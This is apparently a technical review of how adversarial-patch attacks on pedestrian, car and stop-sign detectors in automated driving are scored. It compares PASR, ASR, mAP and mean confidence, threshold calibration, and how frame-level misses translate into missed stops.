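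| Score | What the box covers | Counts as | Precision so far | Recall so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | Person 1, whole body | correct | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| 0.8 | Person 2, head | false alarm | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0.7 | Person 2, legs | false alarm | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.6 | Person 3, whole body | correct | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| 0.5 | Person 4, chest and head | false alarm | 2/5 | 2/4 |

Recall rises only at the first and fourth boxes, so AP is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.375. The score has fallen by more than 60%, although every person still has a box on them. Person 2's box has split into two fragments, and non-maximum suppression keeps both because they don't overlap. Neither fragment covers enough of the body to count as correct. The fragments also lower the precision at Person 3, whose box is perfect.

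### The usual rate and the practical rate

The attack success rate in Cao and colleagues' tests is

ASR = 1 − TP/TP′,

where TP′ is the number of true boxes and TP is the number of those that the detector still matches with an overlap of at least 0.5 and the right class. Unlike mAP, this rate ignores surplus boxes. But it still counts Persons 2 and 4 as hidden, which makes it 50% in the example.

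Their alternative is the Practical Attack Success Rate (PASR). A true box b counts as successfully attacked if IoU(b, d) = 0 for every predicted box d. An image counts as successfully attacked if this is true of at least one of its true boxes. PASR is then the share of successful images:

PASR = (1/T) Σ Ã(xₜ), summed over the T attacked images,

where Ã(xₜ) is 1 if at least one pedestrian in image xₜ has vanished and 0 otherwise. In the example it is 0, because a box touches each of the four people.

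Other teams define a successful attack differently. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) describe one attack that succeeds when the detector gives the target object the label the attacker chose, in a box with an overlap above 0.3. Another team counts a prediction as correct only if its overlap is above 0.5 and its score is above a threshold that depends on the detector. Winter and colleagues call success subjective and recommend measuring location and class separately. Separate measurements would help in assessing braking, since a car that misclassifies a pedestrian as a cyclist probably still slows down.

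### The same patches by both rates

The table gives percentages averaged over the eight datasets other than INRIA. Cao and colleagues optimised the patches for the first two detectors on YOLO v2, and those for YOLO v3-tiny on YOLO v3-tiny itself.

| Detector under test | Patch | mAP | ASR | PASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLO v3 | random noise | 87.61 | 12.09 | 16.99 |
| YOLO v3 | T-SEA | 32.22 | 52.28 | 36.16 |
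| YOLO v3 | P³A | 16.45 | 67.40 | 50.24 |
| Faster R-CNN | random noise | 82.50 | 17.04 | 23.07 |
| Faster R-CNN | T-SEA | 53.39 | 32.41 | 26.03 |
| Faster R-CNN | P³A | 27.00 | 52.55 | 47.46 |
| YOLO v3-tiny | T-SEA | 10.83 | 85.28 | 80.09 |
| YOLO v3-tiny | P³A | 3.21 | 92.09 | 75.34 |

On YOLO v3, the T-SEA patch succeeds in 52.28% of cases by the usual attack success rate (ASR) and 36.16% by PASR. On Faster R-CNN, the patch appears effective by mAP, which is 29 points lower than with random noise, and by ASR, which is 15 points higher, but by PASR it is only 3 points better than noise. Most of its effect on Faster R-CNN seems to be damage to boxes that stay on the person.

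On YOLO v3-tiny, P³A has the higher attack rate by the usual measure, ASR (92.09% against 85.28% for T-SEA), but T-SEA has the higher PASR (80.09% against 75.34%). P³A also has the higher ASR in all 16 comparisons on INRIA and COCO, yet T-SEA has the higher PASR in 5 of them. Cao and colleagues attribute P³A's lower PASR in those 5 to a training step that prepares it for high-resolution images. That can't be the whole reason, because P³A still has the higher ASR in the same comparisons.

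P³A's loss function may explain more of the gap between the usual success rate and PASR. It multiplies a box's confidence by the box's overlap with the largest person in the image, so reducing an overlap from 0.8 to 0.3 lowers the loss. That reduction counts as a success under the usual rate, but under PASR the attack succeeds only when the overlap reaches zero.

Results also vary with the dataset. The T-SEA patch optimised on YOLO v2 has an average PASR of 28.58% on KITTI-i and 46.96% on BDD100K across the seven other detectors. Both datasets contain street images taken from cars. The gap is also about 18 points under the usual rate (31.11% and 49.63%), so the way PASR groups people into images doesn't fully explain it.

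A single average per detector hides this spread. The published averages match those calculated by giving every dataset equal weight, so the 194 images in BDD10K count as much as the 7,804 in nuScenes. KITTI is counted twice, once as single images and once with the three video frames that precede each image.

Older patches perform poorly in this test. The patch by Thys and colleagues hid 74% of people from YOLOv2 in their own experiment. Here, its ASR against the same detector is 21.87%, compared with 17.13% for random noise. A likely reason is that the pedestrians are smaller, since most of the images are wide street views.

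### Counting people or counting images

PASR differs from the usual rate in two ways. It counts a person as missed only if no box overlaps them at all, which can only lower the rate, because anyone missed by this standard is also missed at the usual overlap threshold of 0.5. It also counts by image, which usually raises the rate, because one missed person makes the whole image count as a successful attack.

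If each of n people vanishes with probability q, independently of the others, the probability that at least one vanishes is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 20% and three people, this is 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%. By the rule that Nguyen and colleagues cite, under which every box in the image has to disappear, the attack succeeds in only 0.2³ = 0.8% of images. The table compares both with the rate per person:

| An attack succeeds if | Formula | Three people, independent misses | Three people, misses always coincide |
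| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| at least one person in the image vanishes | 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ | 48.8% | 20% |
| a given person vanishes | q | 20% | 20% |
| everyone in the image vanishes | qⁿ | 0.8% | 20% |

Real images lie somewhere between the last two columns. People in one picture share the lighting and wear the same patch, so the detector tends to miss them together, but it may still detect a person close to the camera when the attack hides someone further away.

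Counting by image explains how PASR can exceed the usual rate. Suppose a patch leaves 20% of people without a good box and 10% without any box. With one person per image, PASR is 10%, half the usual rate. With three people per image and independent misses, PASR is 27%, higher than the usual rate despite the stricter overlap rule. With random noise on YOLO v3, the measured PASR was 16.99% and the ASR was 12.09%, a difference that only counting by image can have caused.

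On INRIA, the overlap rule has the largest effect. The T-SEA patch from YOLO v2 has an average ASR of 53.42% but a PASR of only 24.51%. People probably fill more of these small photographs than of the street images, so a misplaced or partial box is more likely to overlap them.

Counting by image can also lower the miss rate when some images contain many more people than others. If a detector finds the only person in each of nine images and misses all ten people in a tenth image, the miss rate is 53% by person and 10% by image.

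Cao and colleagues don't report how many individual people vanish completely, so readers can't undo the two changes using their tables. The PASR of 36.16% on YOLO v3 would fit a per-person vanishing rate of 36% if every image has one person. If people vanish independently, it would fit a rate of 20% with two people in every image and 14% with three. These differences are large enough to matter when estimating a probability of failure on demand.

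Cao and colleagues justify counting by image on the grounds that a car may hit the one pedestrian it missed, even if it detected all the others. But a warehouse vehicle that stops for any person in view fails only if it misses everyone. If three people are in view and each has an independent 20% chance of being missed, PASR would be 48.8%, while the vehicle would fail 0.8% of the time, so PASR would overstate its failures by a factor of about 60.

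### Whether any touching box would make a car brake

The zero-overlap rule counts a box on a pedestrian's head as a detection that would make the car slow down or stop. This is reasonable for a machine that halts at any "person" box, but a car also needs an estimate of the person's distance, and a badly placed box can make that estimate wrong.

A simple way to estimate a pedestrian's distance with a single camera on a flat road is to assume that the bottom edge of the bounding box marks the person's feet. If the camera is at height H and the bottom edge is actually at height h on the body, the estimated distance is the true distance multiplied by H/(H − h). For a camera at 1.5 m and a box that covers only the upper half of a pedestrian 1.7 m tall, h is 0.85 m and the estimated distance is about 2.3 times the true distance.

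Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h and starts to brake when it estimates that the pedestrian is 20 m away, but the actual distance is 8.7 m. Braking hard, at 8 m/s², the car needs about 12 m to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at roughly 26 km/h. The usual rate could count this box as a missed detection because its overlap is at most 0.5, but PASR would count it as a failed attack.

The distance error depends on which part of the body the box covers. Cao and colleagues describe cases where the detector draws one box on the head and another over the patch and lower body. Because the lower box reaches the feet, it gives the right distance, and a planner that uses the nearest box would brake in time. A car with radar or a laser scanner may not need the box to measure distance. Zero overlap is therefore a sensible test of whether the camera detected something, but a poor way to judge whether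 the car has enough information to stop.

The rule can also undercount misses in crowds. The printed formula accepts any predicted box, whatever its label, so a pedestrian the detector misses completely still counts as detected if the predicted box around the person next to them overlaps their true box by a single pixel. If the published code follows the formula, the box around a parked car behind the pedestrian could also stop an attack from counting as a success.

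A reported object doesn't necessarily lead to braking either. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians try to make an automated car detect a stop sign that isn't there. When a single pedestrian attacked, the driving software repeatedly reported stop signs, but the car never stopped for one. Software may well react differently to a real person in the road, but the assumption that a detection leads to braking needs separate testing.

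Cao and colleagues defend PASR by citing the US rule for automatic emergency braking, which they say requires a 100% pass rate. That requirement supports counting even one missed pedestrian in the car's path as a failure, but it doesn't support accepting a one-pixel overlap as a detection, because the result of a braking test depends on what the car does.

PASR also gives every pedestrian the same weight, even one walking away on the far pavement. Ceccarelli and Montecchi weight each object by its distance, how close its course will bring it to the car, and how soon. They match detections to real objects by the distance between their centres on the ground. With a limit of a few metres, the half-body box above would count as a miss under their rule, because it puts the person 11 m too far away. When they ranked nine detectors on nuScenes this way, the best detector under the dataset's own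 ranking was no longer the preferable one in several settings.

### The detector's own output as ground truth

Both ASR and PASR need true boxes. Cao and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, and Thys and colleagues all take these from the tested detector's own output on the clean images. This avoids labelling tens of thousands of pedestrians by hand, but it leaves out anyone the detector misses without a patch. Liang and colleagues used independently labelled boxes.

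Cao and colleagues keep only images in which YOLO v3 finds at least one person. For PASR, they then drop those in which the detector under test finds nobody. An image in which that detector misses every pedestrian, the worst result for a safety function, therefore doesn't affect its PASR.

Suppose there are 100 pedestrians. Detector A finds 70 in the clean images, and the patch makes it miss 14 of those. Detector B finds 95, and the patch makes it miss 38 of those. Under attack, A therefore misses 44 of the 100 pedestrians and B misses 43. The usual rate counts only pedestrians found in the clean images, so it is 20% for A and 40% for B, which makes A look twice as robust.

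False alarms cause the opposite error. If the detector mistakes a poster for a pedestrian in the clean image, the evaluation treats the poster as a real person and applies a patch to it. If the poster's box then disappears, this counts as a successful attack, even though the detector's output has improved.

The operating threshold determines which of these boxes exist, but Cao and colleagues don't give its value. They also don't report recall on human-labelled boxes, so a reader can't convert any of their success rates into the share of all pedestrians that a detector would miss under attack.

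## When a lower confidence score becomes a missed object

Some researchers report how far an attack lowers the confidence score instead of choosing a rule for what counts as a missed object. Anyone assessing a safety function then has to convert that drop into missed objects, and the average drop isn't enough to do this.

### Two attacks with the same mean fall

Suppose a detector gives ten objects a score of 0.9 each. Attack A lowers all ten scores to 0.6. Attack B lowers four of them to 0.15 and leaves the other six unchanged. Both attacks lower the mean score by 0.3, because ten drops of 0.3 and four drops of 0.75 both add up to 3.

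| Operating threshold | Missed under attack A | Missed under attack B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 4 |

An object's margin is its score minus the operating threshold. The detector misses an object when an attack lowers its score by more than this margin. At a threshold of 0.5, all ten objects start with a margin of 0.4. Attack A reduces every margin to 0.1, so the detector still finds all ten objects. Attack B reduces four of the margins to −0.35 and leaves the other six at 0.4, so the detector misses four objects.

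The miss rate is the share of objects whose margin under attack is negative, so it depends on the lower tail of the margins. High scores on other objects raise the mean, but the detector still misses the four objects that attack B hides. A low percentile is more useful than the mean because if the 5th percentile of the margins under attack is above zero, the detector still finds at least 95% of the objects. Margins just above zero also matter. If fog lowered every score by another 0.15, the detector would miss all ten objects under attack A but still find the remaining six under attack B.

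A mean does put some limits on the miss rate. Say the mean score under attack is μ, the threshold is t, and the detector misses a share p of the objects. The missed objects score below t and the others score at most 1, so μ is at most pt + (1 − p). Rearranging gives

p ≤ (1 − μ)/(1 − t).

At a detection threshold of 0.5, the detector could miss up to 40% of objects even with a mean confidence score of 0.8. The mean would have to be at least 0.975 to guarantee by itself that the detector misses no more than 5%.

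### Mean confidence over every real car

*ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) uses mean confidence as its main measure. It studies a YOLOv3 detector that finds cars in images from a camera high above a street, and an attacker who puts a printed patch on the roof of their own car. The team trains the detector further on 780 images of the street and tests it on 63. Their defence blacks out everything outside the cars' boxes in the training images and puts squares of random noise on the cars, so that the detector learns to rely on the car itself. The last phase of training mixes the original images back in.

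Their measure is

mean confidence = (1/N) Σ sᵢ, summed over all N real cars,

where sᵢ is the score for car i. This includes cars that the detector would have missed without a patch, which many attack success rates leave out. The table shows the mean and standard deviation for four versions of the detector, along with average precision (AP). The attacker has optimised the patch against the version under test.

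| Training | Confidence, no patch | Confidence, patch | AP, no patch | AP, patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Street images only | 0.89 ± 0.10 | 0.11 ± 0.19 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| With simulated weather | 0.96 ± 0.04 | 0.14 ± 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| With weather, random patches and blacked-out backgrounds | 0.81 ± 0.22 | 0.59 ± 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Full ARMOR training | 0.92 ± 0.07 | 0.62 ± 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

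Wang and colleagues compare mean confidence scores with the usual threshold of 0.5 and treat a mean of 0.62 as a detection. But with that mean, up to 76% of the cars could score below 0.5, and knowing the standard deviation hardly narrows the range. If 70% of the cars scored 0.49 and the rest 0.93, the mean would be 0.62 and the standard deviation 0.20, and the detector would miss 70% of the cars. If 77% scored 0.51 and the rest 0.98, the mean and standard deviation would be the same, but the detector would miss none. If the scores followed a bell-shaped distribution, about 27% would fall below the threshold.

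The mean score of 0.14 for the detector trained with simulated weather is more informative because it is so low. With that mean and standard deviation, at least 85% of the cars must score below 0.5. So ARMOR does reduce the number of misses at that threshold, but we can't tell how many remain.

The same problem appears even without an attack. Wang and colleagues filmed palm-sized toy cars to test how motion blur affects detection. Without a patch, ARMOR's mean confidence was 0.65 ± 0.27, compared with 0.95 ± 0.05 for the detector with ordinary fine-tuning. They point out that 0.65 is still above 0.5. But with such a wide spread, ARMOR may well have missed more than a quarter of the toy cars, while the ordinary detector could have missed very few.

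Mean confidence also does not reflect false alarms. The detector in the third row keeps a mean of 0.59 under attack, but its AP is only 0.30 because it has learned to draw boxes on the background. Without the AP column, this detector would look almost as good as the full version.

The street images and the attack come from Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, who defined three measures. With s for a score without the patch and s′ for a score with it, they are:

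- Average objectness reduction rate = the mean of (s − s′)/s over all detected cars.
- Objectness score ratio = the mean of s′ divided by the mean of s, for one car in two sets of video frames.
- Normalised detection rate = the share of frames with s′ ≥ τ, divided by the share of frames with s ≥ τ, at a threshold τ.

Only the normalised detection rate uses a threshold, τ, and Du and colleagues plot it for a range of thresholds. Multiplying it by the detection rate without the patch gives recall under attack at τ. The reduction rate can't be converted in this way. In their digital test on the street images, even a roof patch of random noise lowered scores by 29% on average, against 71% for the optimised patch. At a threshold of 0.5, a car whose score falls by 29% from 0.95 to 0.67 is still detected, but one whose score falls from 0.60 to 0.43 is missed.

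Researchers still use the two measures that have no threshold. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) uses the reduction rate for digital patches because the attack directly suppresses this score. It uses the ratio for printed patches because matching aerial photographs with and without the patch are hard to obtain.

### When the average leaves out the missing objects

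Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, test four detectors that work on point clouds from a laser scanner, using attacks that add, remove or shift points. They count an attack as successful if the detector gives the object the wrong class, or the right class with a confidence below 0.15. They leave out objects that the detector missed without an attack, so their figure is a conditional attack success rate.

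The table shows how the rate changes with the confidence limit, in per cent and averaged over the detectors.

| Attack | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shifting points | 70.2 | 70.2 | 71.1 | 72.4 | 74.2 |
| Adding points | 49.8 | 49.8 | 51.1 | 53.0 | 56.2 |
| Removing points | 48.8 | 48.8 | 49.9 | 51.5 | 54.1 |
| Disrupting internal features | 48.1 | 48.1 | 49.3 | 51.2 | 54.3 |

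All four rates are identical at limits of 0.10 and 0.15, but they rise by about a percentage point between 0.15 and 0.17. Chandorkar and colleagues take the identical rates as evidence that 0.15 is the right limit, which seems doubtful. More likely, the software had already discarded boxes scoring below 0.15, in which case lowering the limit to 0.10 could not change anything.

They also argue that planning software usually accepts boxes with scores as low as 0.10 or 0.15, so a detection that scores 0.18 is still usable. A limit of 0.15 is sensible for such a planner, but against a function with a threshold of 0.5, the same attacks would succeed at least as often as the last column shows, and possibly much more often.

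The study also reports the relative falls in AP and in mean confidence, and the two do not match. When the attack shifts points in nuScenes scenes, AP for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists falls by 85.8% for the detector CenterPoint and by 81.5% for FocalFormer3D, while mean confidence falls by 15.5% and 62.0% respectively. For cars, CenterPoint has a larger fall in AP than FocalFormer3D (65.5% against 38.9%) but a smaller fall in mean confidence (41.8% against 59.2%).

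One possible reason for a small drop in average confidence is that the average covers only the objects the detector still reports. Suppose ten pedestrians score 0.6 each, and an attack removes eight and lowers the other two to 0.5. The average over the remaining two falls by 17%, but if the eight missing pedestrians count as zero, it falls by 83%. The attacks in this study mostly erase objects, so whether missing objects are counted could make a large difference. A small drop may therefore mean either that an attack barely works or that it removed nearly everything it affected.

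### Enough confidence while there is room to stop

A score also has to be high enough early enough. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, test this with a simulated car approaching a stop sign at 30 miles an hour. Their stopping distance in metres is

sd = vr/3.6 + v²/(250f),

where v is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyres and road. At 48.29 km/h, with a reaction time of one second and a friction of 0.75 for dry asphalt, the car travels 13.4 m before braking and 12.4 m while braking, or about 25.8 m in all. The simulations use 25.55 m.

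Five detectors, all trained on the same general photo collection, score the sign at each distance. The team sets any score below 0.20 to zero, then averages the five scores. The average must reach 0.75 before the car is 25.55 m from the sign and must not fall below 0.75 after that. The team ran 972 combinations of weather and partly covered signs, then 1,056 harsher ones that included altered signs.

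With a clean sign in clear weather, the mean passes 0.75 well before the stopping distance. At 25.55 m, three of the failures they describe look like this:

| Scene | Mean confidence at 25.55 m |
| --- | --- |
| Tree partly covering the sign, heavy rain and fog | about 0.70 |
| Sign with altered colour, contrast and texture, clear weather | about 0.40 |
| Altered sign, dense fog and low sun | about 0.02 |

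In a run with a real car at 25 miles an hour, a person stood partly in front of the sign. The mean confidence score was about zero at 19 m, the distance the car needed to stop comfortably, and passed 0.75 only at around 13 m. A patch test that ignores distance would count a detection at 13 m as a success for the detector, although the car could no longer stop comfortably in time.

The team chose these cases to illustrate how a failure can happen and does not report what share of scenarios fail.

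The average is also taken over detectors, not objects. A mean of 0.40 could come from two detectors that score the sign at 1.0 and three that score it at zero, or from five that all score it at 0.40. With a threshold of 0.5, a car using one of these detectors, picked at random, would have a two in five chance of detecting the sign in the first case and no chance in the second. Five scores of 0.70 fail the test, while four scores of 0.94 and one of zero pass it. Vassilev and colleagues therefore also report the standard deviation across detectors, which distinguishes these cases.

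The fixed distance is a bigger problem in the rain. For wet asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.25, the paper's formula gives a stopping distance of 50.7 m, yet the rainy scenarios still use the dry-road distance of 25.55 m. A scenario could therefore pass even though the car would slide past the sign.

### The case for measuring confidence

Confidence scores are still worth reporting because they can show that an attack has weakened detection before it causes any misses. At a threshold of 0.5, Attack A causes no misses, so its miss count is the same as that of an attack with no effect, but it reduces every object's margin above the threshold by three quarters.

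Mean confidence also changes smoothly. With a detection threshold of 0.5, an object whose score falls from 0.51 to 0.49 adds one to the miss count but barely changes the mean. This makes the mean helpful when a team compares two defences on a few dozen images, where a handful of objects near the threshold can decide which defence looks better by miss count.

Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems*, make a similar argument from the attacker's side. They object that mean average precision makes a yes-or-no decision about each box, so it can be zero for both a weak attack and a strong one. They track the average change in confidence at each step of the attack's optimisation instead:

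(1/N) Σ (cₜ,ᵢ − cₜ₋₁,ᵢ), summed over all N candidate boxes,

where cₜ,ᵢ is the raw confidence value of box i at step t, before the network converts it to a score between 0 and 1.

The change in raw confidence values across all candidate boxes is useful for checking whether an attack is still improving, but it is a poor guide to missed detections. Most candidate boxes lie on empty background, and equal falls in the raw value, which a sigmoid converts to the confidence score, produce unequal falls in that score. Subtracting 2 from the raw value lowers one object's score from 0.95 to 0.72 and another's from 0.60 to 0.17.

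Publishing each object's confidence score under attack, with zero for objects that have no predicted box, would keep the advantages of measuring confidence and let each operator count the misses at their own threshold.

### Lowering the threshold

If an attack only lowers confidence scores, a lower threshold should bring some missed objects back. This works only if the real objects still score higher than the false boxes.

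The first two detectors in the ARMOR table have almost the same mean confidence under attack, 0.11 and 0.14, but their AP is 0.27 and 0.95. AP can't be higher than the highest recall at any threshold, so the detector with an AP of 0.95 still has a correct box for at least about 95% of the cars, and most of those boxes score higher than the false ones. A very low threshold could recover them. For the detector with an AP of 0.27, many cars either have no correct box or have one that scores lower than false boxes. This is the reverse of the problem with Cao and colleagues' pedestrian results, where AP could collapse even though every person still had a box.

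Even with an AP of 0.95, false alarms on ordinary images may rule out such a low threshold.

Liang and colleagues' threshold tests on patched people did not count false alarms. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, do count them, for bad weather instead of attacks. They leave the detector YOLOv8x unchanged and choose a separate threshold for each weather condition with a method called conformal risk control. For fog, it works as follows:

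1. Take n labelled images of foggy scenes, the calibration images.
2. For a threshold τ, work out the share of objects that the detector misses in each image, and average these shares to get R(τ).
3. Choose the highest τ for which (n/(n + 1)) R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α, where α is the miss budget.

The extra 1/(n + 1) allows for the detector missing everything in the next image. With a budget of 20% and n = 128 calibration images, the average miss share on those images can be at most 19.4%.

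The expected miss share on a new foggy image is guaranteed to be at most 20%, however the detector works internally. The guarantee requires the new image and the calibration images to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all are drawn at random from the same source. The guarantee covers only the average, so the detector may still miss every object in a particular image.

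DAWN is a small collection of traffic photographs taken in bad weather. With a separate confidence threshold for each weather condition, the detector missed between 18.8% and 19.4% of objects in new images in every condition. With a single threshold for all weather, it missed 25.1% in fog. The separate thresholds came with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

The trade-off between missed objects and false alarms was much worse at night. On BDD100K, a confidence threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Bringing the miss rate back within the 20% limit meant accepting between 43 and 117 false alarms per image.

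Some objects stay missed however low the confidence threshold is set. The detector failed to find 11% to 18% of objects even when the team kept every box with a score above 0.001. Where that share is 18%, no threshold can meet a limit of 10% missed objects.

Taylor and colleagues therefore propose setting the price directly. The operator chooses λ, the number of false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. If a box has probability p of being a real object, keeping it costs 1 − p expected false alarms and dropping it costs λp, so the software should keep it when

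p ≥ 1/(1 + λ).

For λ = 10, the cut is 9.1%. Choosing λ is clearer than choosing a threshold, but the method needs accurate probabilities. In DAWN's fog images, 17% of the boxes near that cut were real, so the model, which was fitted on other driving images, underestimated their probability of being real by almost half. The team still plans to add a guaranteed miss budget to this method.

### Why the guarantee lapses under attack

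An attacker, unlike fog, can adapt to the confidence threshold. Someone who wears an adversarial patch chooses it to make the image differ from those on which the detector works, so that image is not exchangeable with calibration images that contain no patches.

The theoretical bound for this situation is of little use. Taylor and colleagues explain that it loosens in proportion to the total-variation distance between the calibration and test distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no images in common. If every attacked image contains a patch and no calibration image does, the distance is 1, and the bound on the share of misses rises above 100%.

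The method can even make an attack easier, because it chooses the highest threshold that meets the miss budget and so leaves objects' scores little margin above it. For example, the aerial detector trained with simulated weather gives scores of 0.96 ± 0.04 without a patch. If these scores follow a bell curve, a 20% miss budget would put the threshold near 0.93. The patch optimised against this detector lowers the mean score to 0.14, and more than 95% of the cars would then score below the threshold.

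An operator could add patched images to the calibration set, which would restore the guarantee for images with the same mix of patches. But the attacker can then make a new patch. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a detector trained with simulated weather had a mean confidence of 0.36 against a patch optimised on the original detector, and 0.14 against a patch optimised on the weather-trained detector itself. A threshold calibrated on the first patch could easily be too high for the second.

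## From missed frames to missed stops

Most of the rates so far are measured per image, but a moving vehicle captures many images of the same hazard before it has to stop. When a car drives up to a stop sign, the whole approach is one demand on the safety function, which fails if the car doesn't stop in time. A detector that misses the sign in half the frames might cause almost no missed stops, or one on every second approach, depending on which frames are affected.

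### From the camera to the brake

In a typical driving system, a tracker links detections across camera frames. It also predicts where each object will appear next, so it can keep tracking an object that the detector briefly misses. A planner then decides whether the car has to stop, and a controller applies the brakes.

Trackers filter out brief errors by counting frames. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes trackers that start following an object after H detections in a row and drop it after R misses in a row. The driving system Baidu Apollo uses H = 4 and R = 6, and one research tracker uses H = 4 and R = 40. At 35 mph and 20 frames a second, a car travels about 5 m during six missed frames and 31 m during forty. Once a tracker is following a sign, the detector can therefore miss it in several frames without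 any effect on the brakes.

Requiring four detections in a row can also make the car miss a sign. If the detector finds the sign only in every second frame, the tracker never starts following it and the car drives past it.

### Misses in a row

Suppose a detector misses 50% of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability of ten in a row is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If the detector misses either all ten frames or none, the probability is 50%. For cases in between, if the probability that a miss follows a miss is c, the probability of ten in a row is 0.5 × c⁹.

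| c | Ten misses in a row |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 (independent frames) | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 46% |
| 1 (frames fail together) | 50% |

A rule that requires confirmation makes independent misses more dangerous. In the simulations in *AdROD*, the car brakes only after it has detected the sign in at least three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive. This prevents braking for brief false alarms. If the window is ten frames and each has an independent 50% chance of a miss, the car fails to confirm the sign 15% of the time, compared with 0.1% if a single detection were enough.

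A printed patch makes consecutive frames more likely to fail together, because it stays on the object and the network's weights don't change. At 30 km/h and 20 frames a second, the car moves 42 cm between frames, so a sign 15 m away looks only about 3% larger in the next one. If the patch hides the sign in one frame, it will probably hide it in the next. The distance, angle and light change more over a whole approach, so the misses tend to come in blocks.

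The outdoor test in *AdROD* shows such a block of missed frames. The team attached a printed patch to a stop sign on a private road and drove a camera towards it from 20 m away. With no defence in place, the patch had no effect between 20 and 12 m. It succeeded in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 m, in all of them between 8 and 4 m, and in 46% over the last few metres. At constant speed that averages about 45% of frames, but all the misses fall within the last 12 m.

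An average over frames discards their order, and so does the image-level PASR of Cao and colleagues. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) instead measures the length of each run of successfully attacked frames. But its frames are half a second apart, so the results can't show whether the object reappears between frames.

### Stopping for a patched sign

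*AdROD* tests a defence that generates new variants of the detector while the car is driving, so an attacker can't optimise a patch for the exact network in use. One version, AdROD-I, runs ten variants on every frame. Another, AdROD-II, runs only the ordinary detector until a tracked object abruptly disappears for three frames, then uses the variants to look for it. In the outdoor test, the average attack success rate was 2.5% with AdROD-I and 5.8% with AdROD-II.

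The team then simulated a car approaching a patched stop sign at 20 to 40 km/h, with perception and control both running 20 times a second. A stop is safe if the car halts before the line, and marginal if it halts on the line or slightly beyond it. A stop is missed if the car never confirms the sign and so doesn't brake. With a clean sign, all versions stopped safely at every speed.

| Version | 20–35 km/h, 20 Hz | 40 km/h, 20 Hz | 40 km/h, 5–10 Hz |
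| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | results worsen quickly with speed | many missed stops | little further change |
| AdROD-I | no missed stops | no missed stops | no missed stops |
| AdROD-II | no missed stops | a rare missed stop | more missed and marginal stops |

Adjusting the patch's brightness towards that of its surroundings weakens the attack. At 40 km/h, the undefended car still missed more than half its stops when the team adjusted the brightness most of the way, and over 10% when they adjusted it fully.

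AdROD-II has trouble at 40 km/h because there is too little time for it to track the sign, lose it for three frames and find it again, which it must do before the car can confirm the sign. At that speed, the car travels 1.7 m in three frames at 20 Hz and 6.7 m at 5 Hz. The sign is also visible in fewer frames, so the tracker may never start following it. In that case, the tracker registers no disappearance and the defence stays off. A patch that already works when the sign first comes into view would exploit the same weakness at any speed.

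The undefended car's results depend mainly on its speed and hardly at all on the perception rate. If each frame gave the car an independent chance to see the sign, cutting the rate from 20 to 5 Hz would remove three quarters of those chances and should cause many more missed stops. It doesn't, which suggests that the car misses the sign for many frames in a row.

The outdoor and simulated results are inconsistent if they measure the same attack. Outdoors, an undefended car at 40 km/h would get about 14 frames between 20 and 12 m, where the patch has no effect, so it could confirm the sign in time. In the simulation, the car often fails to confirm the sign in time. Either the simulated patch works from further away or the simulated detector finds the sign later. The paper gives no frame-level success rates for the simulated drives, so we can't tell what rate produced the missed stops.

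The results also depend on the computer. On the Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for robots and vehicles, AdROD-I runs at 5.4 frames a second and AdROD-II at an average of 13.9 while under attack, so neither reaches 20 Hz. AdROD-I missed no stops at the lower rates, so the slower hardware affects its results less than AdROD-II's.

In a vehicle security challenge run by a third party, the defences were weaker. A camera on a vehicle travelling at 20 km/h recorded patched signs at 10 frames a second. The stronger of two patches succeeded in 75.9% of frames without a defence, 31.0% with AdROD-I and 34.5% with AdROD-II. The team analysed the recordings afterwards, so the test did not measure whether the attack would make a vehicle miss a stop.

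### Where the misses fall

The patch in these tests came from a design called SysAdv, which Wang, Luo and colleagues developed in 2023 after finding that earlier stop-sign attacks didn't make a car run the sign. They printed the patched signs, filmed them from the driving lane at distances of 45 to 4 m, and measured how often each detector missed the sign in each distance range. A simulated car then approached a stop sign ten times at each speed, while the software randomly dropped detections at the rate measured for each range.

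The table shows missed frames and stop-sign violations. The clean-sign column averages the published detection rates over the same nine distance ranges as the patched-sign column. A dash marks a speed that the team left out because the car didn't reliably stop even for a clean sign.

| Detector and patch | Missed frames, clean sign | Missed frames, patched sign | Violations at 25 / 30 / 35 mph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
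| YOLO v2, original RP₂ | 66.4% | 71.2% | 0% / – / – |
| YOLO v2, RP₂ with SysAdv | 66.4% | 87.8% | 100% / – / – |
| YOLO v3, original FTE | 44.5% | 53.3% | 0% / 0% / – |
| YOLO v3, FTE with SysAdv | 44.5% | 70.4% | 40% / 100% / – |
| YOLO v5, original FTE | 26.0% | 41.0% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
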